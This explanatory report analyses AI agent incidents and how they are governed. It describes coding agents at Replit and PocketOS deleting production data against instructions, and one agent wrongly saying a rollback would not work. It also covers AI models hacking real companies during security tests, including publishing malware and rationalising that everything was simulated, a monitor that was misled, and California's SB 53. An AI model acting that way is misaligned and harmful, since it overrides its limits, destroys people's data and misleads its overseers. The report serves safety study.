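The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. He was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and an AI writes it. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the database after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

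Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, and the agent had direct access to it, so it did not need to bypass any access control. Lemkin had assumed that development and the live app used separate databases.

Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, because Replit had no setting to enforce it. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data.

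Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when asked to explain, called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and attributed it to panic. A language model generated that explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data, but a more trusting user might have given up on records that still existed.

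Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV. Within days Replit announced that it would give every app separate development and production databases, make restoring easier and let the agent consult the company's internal documentation. It also announced a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risk to their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses its own. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

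### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a different coding agent, Cursor using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for tests, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that authorises requests to Railway's software, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed the holder to delete production data. The deletion took one command and nine seconds. Afterwards, the agent wrote that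 it had guessed the command would affect only staging.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed on the Monday, more than 30 hours into the outage, that PocketOS had its data back. Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that it keeps additional copies at another site in case of disasters, and that the agent's command had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had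 48 hours to undo it, but a command sent directly by a program took effect without that delay. Railway has since added a delay for direct commands too.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full authority, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but that the sign-up steps didn't make the choice obvious. In both accounts, the easiest option gave the token far more power than its purpose required.

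Recovery was less complete in a July 2026 case. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count alone also doesn't show how often agents cause damage, since that depends on how many tasks they completed.

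Some reports of AI agents deleting data turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, a story spread that a rogue agent had deleted the edited footage of a Swedish reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, and postponed the premiere to 2027 to re-edit the whole season (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). Many of the protections against people deleting irreplaceable data also apply to AI agents.

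### When lost data is a catastrophe

The 2004 definition compares the harm of a failure with the benefit of correct service. If an agent saves a hobbyist an afternoon of programming but deletes a database of 300 film reviews, rewriting them might take ten afternoons, which is annoying but not catastrophic. If the agent saves a hospital technician an afternoon but deletes the list of patients' drug allergies, a doctor might prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient. The patient could then die, a harm that no amount of saved programming time would outweigh.

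The harm from a deletion does not depend only on the type of owner, though. A hospital with an hour-old copy and printed charts on every ward may lose very little, while a hobbyist may lose the only photographs of a dead parent. Engineers who plan for data loss therefore ask how old the newest intact copy is and how long it takes to restore. Restoration time matters even if the data survives. PocketOS's bookings were restored, but too late for the customers who came to the counter on Saturday morning.

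The answer also depends on how much of the agent's work one counts as the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that PocketOS's agent was saving an engineer one hour, worth $100, and that 50 rental firms each lost $2,000. The harm would be $100,000, a thousand times the benefit of the task. The same loss might look modest compared with a year of the agent's useful work. The comparison with a single task is more useful for setting permissions, because an owner has to decide whether that task is worth the risk to the data.

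By this test, the SaaStr deletion was probably not the catastrophe the agent called it, because Lemkin recovered the records and was still building the app. A command to delete a volume looks the same whether the volume holds film reviews or allergy lists. The agent may be unable to tell them apart, so the owner has to grade the data before the agent starts work.

### Scoring agents by the severity of their mistakes

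Most benchmarks for agents report the share of tasks completed, so a formatting mistake counts as much as a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how severe the failures were, citing the Replit deletion as one of their reasons. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted each task five times.

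A language model then read the log of each attempt and looked for violations of written constraints. On τ-bench the agent had to verify customers' identity, charge and refund the correct amounts, make no unauthorised changes and resist attempts to get round the airline's policy. The judge graded each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the worst violation set the grade for the task. The safety score is:

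1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those tasks)

Two very different agents can get the same score.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 10% | 2.5% |
| Severity of each violation | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Safety score | 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975 | 1 − 0.025 × 1.0 = 0.975 |
| Severe violations in 10,000 tasks | 0 | 250 |

Agent B completes more tasks without any violation, so a buyer who looked at that figure alone would choose it, even though it is the only agent that causes the worst kind of harm. The average severity shows this difference, which is why Rabanser and colleagues report it separately.

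The tie comes from the weights, which make one severe violation equal to four mild ones. The 2004 definition treats a catastrophic failure as orders of magnitude worse than a minor one. If a mild violation had a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.25, agent A would score 0.9999 and agent B would stay at 0.975.

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability in their overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average would hide catastrophic harm that an agent causes 1 per cent of the time. They propose treating safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it.

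The most recent models violated the constraints much less often than older ones, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Severe violations were rare, but Rabanser and colleagues think even a few, such as exposing personal data, could rule an agent out for high-stakes work.

The tests were too small to show how rare severe violations are. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 attempts. If a model committed no severe violations in any of them, its rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent by the rule of three, or 23 a day for an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day. The true limit is higher because five attempts at the same task are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can also make mistakes. A clean score on such a benchmark is therefore poor grounds for giving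 an agent access to data that has no backup.

### Evidence that agents did not use

An agent would be much less dangerous if it noticed its mistakes in time. Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs, and the results suggest that agents rarely do.

Agents acted on evidence against the error in only seven of the 68 runs whose logs contained it. In 41 runs, the evidence reached an agent that never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

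An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one, and soon got stuck in the same way.

The annotator judged that saving the agent's state at intervals and restoring it to a point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the wrong information had already spread to state that several agents shared. Somebody also has to notice the error before restoring the agent, and saved states do not help with that.

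For agents that work on live systems, even 35 is probably too optimistic. None of the runs changed an outside system, and returning a coding agent to an earlier state does not bring back a volume it has deleted. Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated completed actions, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same key. But a language model rewrites the request each time. If the wording or amount differs slightly, a key derived from the original request may not match the new one, and the bank may pay twice.

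The annotator had more confidence in checks from outside the agent. A separate judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs, and a contract fixing the task and permitted actions at the start could have caught it in 64. These are the annotator's opinions based on the logs, since nobody reran the agents with the checks in place.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers faced fast, hard-to-reverse software errors well before language models. On 1 August 2012 a trading program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million. SEC (2013), a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the market. The move broke a function that Knight no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight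 installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders then activated the broken function. It could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

In 45 minutes the router sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight traded 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. Other firms had taken the other side of those trades, so Knight could not simply restore an earlier state of its accounts. Investors rescued it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, as Finextra reports.

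An internal system had also warned Knight, sending 97 emails about the error before the market opened that morning. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived. As in most of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the evidence was available and nobody used it.

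US rules already required brokers to have limits that would have contained the damage. The market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to control the risks of their trading systems to protect themselves, other firms and the market. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check just before orders reached the market, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight's financial controls also could not block orders once the firm as a whole had passed its pre-set capital thresholds.

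By a rough calculation, such a check might have prevented most of Knight's loss. The router sent about 1,500 orders a second. A control that allowed an average of 100 orders for each of the 212 customer orders would have stopped it after 21,200 orders, or about 14 seconds, without needing any information about the broken function. If losses had grown in proportion to orders, Knight would have lost about $2.4 million instead of $460 million.

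Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticised the firm's review of its safeguards. Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, when it should have started as hazard analysis does, by asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

### What each limit stops, and what gets past it

Replit's agent and PocketOS's agent had both been given written instructions not to do what they did. Such instructions probably make violations rarer, but they are only input to the same model whose mistakes they are meant to prevent. Crane calls them "advisory, not enforcing". The limits below work whether or not the model follows its instructions.

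**Rate and spending limits** suit harm that builds up through repetition, as it did at Knight. An agent limited to 50 emails an hour cannot send a million overnight. But PocketOS lost its database through a single command that cost nothing, so no such limit would have helped. Limits on each agent can also add up to a large total. If a company runs 200 agents and lets each spend $1,000, a shared fault could cost it $200,000. The market access rule applies thresholds to the whole firm for this reason.

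**Approval for irreversible actions** guards against a single destructive command. The approval has to come through a channel that the agent cannot operate, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, or the agent may give the approval itself. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Operator, an OpenAI agent, bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. Many users would also soon tire of the requests and click "yes" without reading, since 200 requests a day at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes. Even a careful reader can be misled if the request repeats the agent's own mistake. PocketOS's engineers, for example, might well have agreed if asked whether to delete a staging volume.

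**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. A token restricted to web addresses could not have deleted PocketOS's data, but one restricted to a single Railway project might have if the project included the production system. The principle gives little protection when the task itself is dangerous, such as clearing out old databases, because the agent needs permission to delete. An agent can also apply a permitted action to the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that an agent cannot "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for AI tools because it offers a fixed set of actions. Permissions also restrict an agent only where other software enforces them, and some AI models have broken into real systems during tests.

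**Separate test and production systems** would have prevented the SaaStr deletion. PocketOS already had them, but the token worked in both. Even with separate systems, if an agent removes a column from a table in the development database and the user publishes the new version, the update may also delete that column and its contents from the live database.

**Backups outside the agent's reach** protect against deletion, provided the agent can't find a credential that can delete them. Crane describes PocketOS's backups as a copy "in the same blast radius as the original", so a single action could destroy both, which is a common-cause failure. Backups are less useful against gradual damage. If an agent corrupts one phone number in 50 and nobody notices for six weeks, a company that keeps its backups for 30 days will find the wrong numbers in every copy. Backups also can't recall a sent email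 or make a leaked password secret again.

**Staged changes and delayed deletion** give people time to intervene. Railway's website collects changes and shows them for review before they take effect, but PocketOS's agent bypassed that review by sending its command to an older interface. The 48-hour delay Railway has since added to that interface would have made the deletion easy to reverse. It would not help with an archive deleted on a Friday evening if nobody tried to open it until Monday. A delay can also be harmful, for example when a company has published customers' records by mistake and needs to remove them at once.

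All these limits make an agent slower or less capable, and someone has to set them up. A professional developer may know to check what a token permits, but vibe coding attracts people who have never seen a token. Abdelwahab acknowledges that many of Railway's newer users come to it through an agent and have much less experience than the engineers it originally served. These users are unlikely to review a list of database changes or to realise that a backup shares a volume with the original, so the platform's default settings matter most for them. Replit now separates the databases automatically, which also protects users who would not have read a warning in the manual.

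## AI models that broke into real systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, which developers run to measure how well a model can hack. An internet connection was open during the tests, although the testers believed they had cut it off and left the models only fictional targets to attack. The attacks therefore reached organisations that were neither using nor testing the models.

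Unlike the coding agents at Replit and PocketOS, which were supposed to leave live data alone, these models were instructed to attack. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. To measure its models' full ability, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its released products.

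### What the models did

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. In July, it described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The four incidents involved four versions of its model Claude and seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

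| Model | Known harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Entered a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied user records from a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted a user account | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
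| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's live database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package |
| Internal research model | Entered one company's system, downloaded files and left a remote-control script | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. The fictional company in the test also shared its name with a real one. Google says the model stopped each time, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it apparently took no information.

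Meta has revealed the least. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) describes its statement as brief and vague. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report that the model changed another company's internal systems. In August, Meta promised a "full retrospective", according to Fortune (2026).

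### Isolation as a bound on harm

A sealed test environment limits the severity of harm whatever the model does, like the dose cap on an insulin pump. If the seal holds, a run can at worst damage a fictional company, so removing the other safeguards seemed acceptable.

Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew about the open connection until July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When that failed, nothing else prevented a model instructed to attack from reaching the public internet.

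According to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular has confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI were part of the same issue. This was a common-cause failure, since the four companies shared a supplier. Their disclosures are therefore weaker evidence of a general loss of control over AI than four unrelated ones would be.

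Isolation can also fail without a configuration mistake. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, its models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An environment that contains one model may therefore fail to contain a more capable one.

### False information and discounted evidence

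The models reached real systems through an open internet connection, but that doesn't explain why they attacked those systems. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could search. A model that believed it was offline had some reason to treat any website it found as part of the exercise, since such exercises often include realistic details.

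In July Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. By September it had decided that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. Its researchers had shown the results that Mythos 5 received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. Early in the run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems showed a date in 2026, although that date was correct.

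The researchers also edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. With clearer signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. But its behaviour hardly changed, and it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, although in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

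Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to act against it, because the company was reachable and had the right name. In reruns it did so about 69 per cent of the time. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

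Anthropic calls the two underlying problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

### How the diagnosis depends on the boundary

The chain from fault to failure looks different depending on which system an investigator analyses.

| System | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
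| The model | A learned tendency towards biased reasoning or recklessness | The conclusion that a real company is part of the exercise | The model issues a harmful command |
| The test environment | An open route to the internet | A live connection to an outside system | The attack leaves the environment |
| The whole testing programme | A misunderstanding about internet access that no check caught | A run with neither isolation nor safeguards | A third party suffers harm |

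The false statement in the prompt is an external disturbance if the boundary includes only the model. If the boundary includes the whole programme, both the false statement and the model's poor judgment are internal faults, and the programme's managers are responsible for them. Anthropic adopted the wider boundary in July, when it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

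The first row also depends on what counts as correct service. The written prompt set no limits, so a model that attacked whatever it could reach was arguably following it. But the 2004 taxonomy defines correct service by the system's intended function, and nobody intended the model to attack a third party.

### An engineering lapse or poor judgment?

In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. Constantin similarly calls them a sandbox failure rather than an escape. Security experts quoted in Simmons's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (2026) concluded that companies need better operational controls. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google called its case "mistaken identity", and its vice president of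 security engineering said "the model acted appropriately".

Good evidence supports this reading. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, kept to the assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done. Small changes to the set-up also made a large difference. The internal research model went looking for other targets after its practice machine shut down on schedule. When researchers reran that moment and let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the command to end the task did not work. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated.

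The set-up is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because different models behaved very differently in the same test. Anthropic ran its models through a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 12 per cent for Sonnet 5. Training probably accounts for part of the gap. Anthropic had prepared exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. It now regards that decision as a mistake.

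The exact percentages deserve caution. A program set up the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and models that did harm wrote, correctly, that at least part of their surroundings was fake. Language models also graded most of the results.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, avoids some of these problems. Its testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so a failure to isolate the model cannot explain the unauthorised actions it took on the live internet.

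Both readings are partly right, because the open connection made the four incidents possible and the models' judgment determined how much damage followed. Repairing the isolation is the quicker and more certain remedy for a test laboratory. But many agents in ordinary use need the internet, so their safety depends more on judgment and on other limits, such as restricted permissions.

### How the incidents came to light

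Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the first three incidents the next day among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. However, security systems at PyPI, the public software repository that Mythos 5 had used, had removed the malicious package within an hour.

The first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. METR is conducting its own investigation with unusually wide access, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

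Google disclosed its incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant companies in late July, but 凤凰网科技, citing the Journal, reported in *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026) that Irregular had informed Google in May. If May is correct, warning Irregular's other customers then could have revealed the open connection two months earlier.

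### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and resumed them under new rules, which also apply to outside testers. Environments have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before every test. They must also check that each task has a solution, since models tend to look elsewhere when a task has none. Google says Irregular has changed its testing processes too.

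Prompts must now state which targets are in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the test environment's isolation fails and makes the claim false. The instruction's effect can fade quickly, however. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder about scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

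Anthropic therefore added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also tested a new monitor that reviews records after the event. This test exposed another common-cause failure, because a monitor that reads an AI's own account of events can repeat the AI's mistake. The monitor, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the prompts, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

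### Catastrophes, lesser failures or near misses

Applying the 2004 definition means weighing the harm against the benefit of the test, which was one more measurement of a model's hacking ability. The known harm was exposed data, a deleted account, altered systems and the work of cleaning up. This harm may well outweigh the value of a single run, and the victims received none of the benefit. But no company has reported an injury or the loss of an essential service, so the Anthropic incidents are best described as failures with real but limited harm.

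Strictly, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Google's case comes closest, if its account is accurate, although the three companies still had to deal with an intrusion. METR (2026) uses the term more loosely, applying it to two attacks on its own systems even though the attackers in one used up a substantial amount of its computing credit. Meta's case is too poorly documented to grade. Of two AI-generated entries in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists harm to property and disruption, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred.

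All of these incidents were near misses rather than catastrophes, and the harm stayed small partly through luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies that examine new software in isolation, but ordinary users' computers could have installed it too.

The internal research model's decision to stop was also less dependable than it first appeared. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If each further block of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be:

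1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, a model that fails to stop early might continue indefinitely.

Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of its name, and the internal research model attacked one because its network address was close to the original target's. Neither choice depended on how much damage an intrusion could do, so either victim could have been a medical clinic. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warns in a letter that a more capable model could compromise critical infrastructure or financial systems in a similar way. These incidents show how this could happen but not how likely it is, because they are few, share a cause and mostly involved poorly protected systems.

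The danger could also spread between agents. OpenAI's models had used an internal message board to help one another before the Hugging Face breach. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that personal agents connected by email and shared documents would provide what a worm needs, a worm being a program that copies itself from one system to the next. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its incidents, so those incidents provide no direct evidence for this scenario.

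People can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. For example, after the MCAS failure the day before the first 737 MAX crash, the captain's report left out the most important symptoms. Google did not publish its incidents at first because it did not consider them examples of misalignment. Even if Gemini behaved well, the incidents pointed to an open connection at a supplier that three other AI companies were also using.

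## California's SB 53: a legal threshold for catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and report on catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A robotaxi killing one pedestrian is a catastrophic failure under the 2004 definition but falls far below California's threshold. Unlike aviation's rules, SB 53 sets no limit on how probable a catastrophe may be.

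### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combines several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them. It must be "foreseeable and material". The developer's work with a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm, and the harm must exceed one of the two numbers. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

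- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Summaries sometimes obscure this structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, as if any one were enough to make a risk catastrophic. But under the statute, a model that might escape its developer's control but could not hurt anyone or damage anything poses no catastrophic risk.

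The law counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 51 serious injuries meet the casualty threshold just as 51 deaths would. It counts property damage separately, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

A lawyer could argue that the phrase "arising from a single incident" limits only property damage, because it comes directly after the property clause. But the list of conduct depends on the same phrase, so that reading would count any 51 deaths, whatever the model had done. The legislature is unlikely to have intended this.

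The statute also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. If an AI-run cyberattack reduced a bank's market value by $5 billion and caused damage that cost $200 million to repair, only the $200 million could count.

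In an early version of the bill analysed by the California State Assembly, the threshold was more than 100 people and independent audits were to begin in 2030. By September 2025, the Assembly was analysing a version with the present threshold of 50 and no audits. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. Lawmakers had widened the definition of catastrophe but weakened oversight of developers and the penalties they could face.

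### Who must report what

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The amount of computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, because a company that finds a more efficient way to train can produce a more capable model that falls below the threshold.

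| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the model's release |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
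| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but urgent warnings go to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation.

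SB 53 separately defines a "critical safety incident", using four categories. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Two others cover death or bodily injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by a loss of control over the model, so a single death can be reportable. The last requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception.

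Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be liable. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it. Large developers can be fined for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow their own frameworks. The statute sets no penalty for causing a catastrophe, though other laws may.

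*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Legislating early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so fast.

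### The first test of the reporting threshold

*'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's test agents compromised the company's own systems and broke into Hugging Face. This was a cyberattack without human direction, which is one of the kinds of conduct SB 53 lists. But it is not known to have caused any deaths or injuries, or damage near a billion dollars. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

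Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), however, reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called it unclear whether developers had to report this or any other incident of the past year. The deception category is the most open to dispute, because someone has to judge whether a model's behaviour shows "materially increased" risk.

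In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

A high reporting threshold undermines the law's purpose of gathering evidence, because catastrophes are rare and a state that receives reports mainly about catastrophes will learn very little. Waymo's school-bus defect was discovered through traffic violations in which nobody was hurt, and reports of AI models entering outside systems could reveal defects in the same way. Singer and colleagues also recommend that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

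The state has meanwhile pursued OpenAI under more general law. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in September, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Lecher reports that the suit alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that it also alleges public nuisance. Bonta wants civil penalties and a court order to change how OpenAI works. No court has ruled on these allegations.

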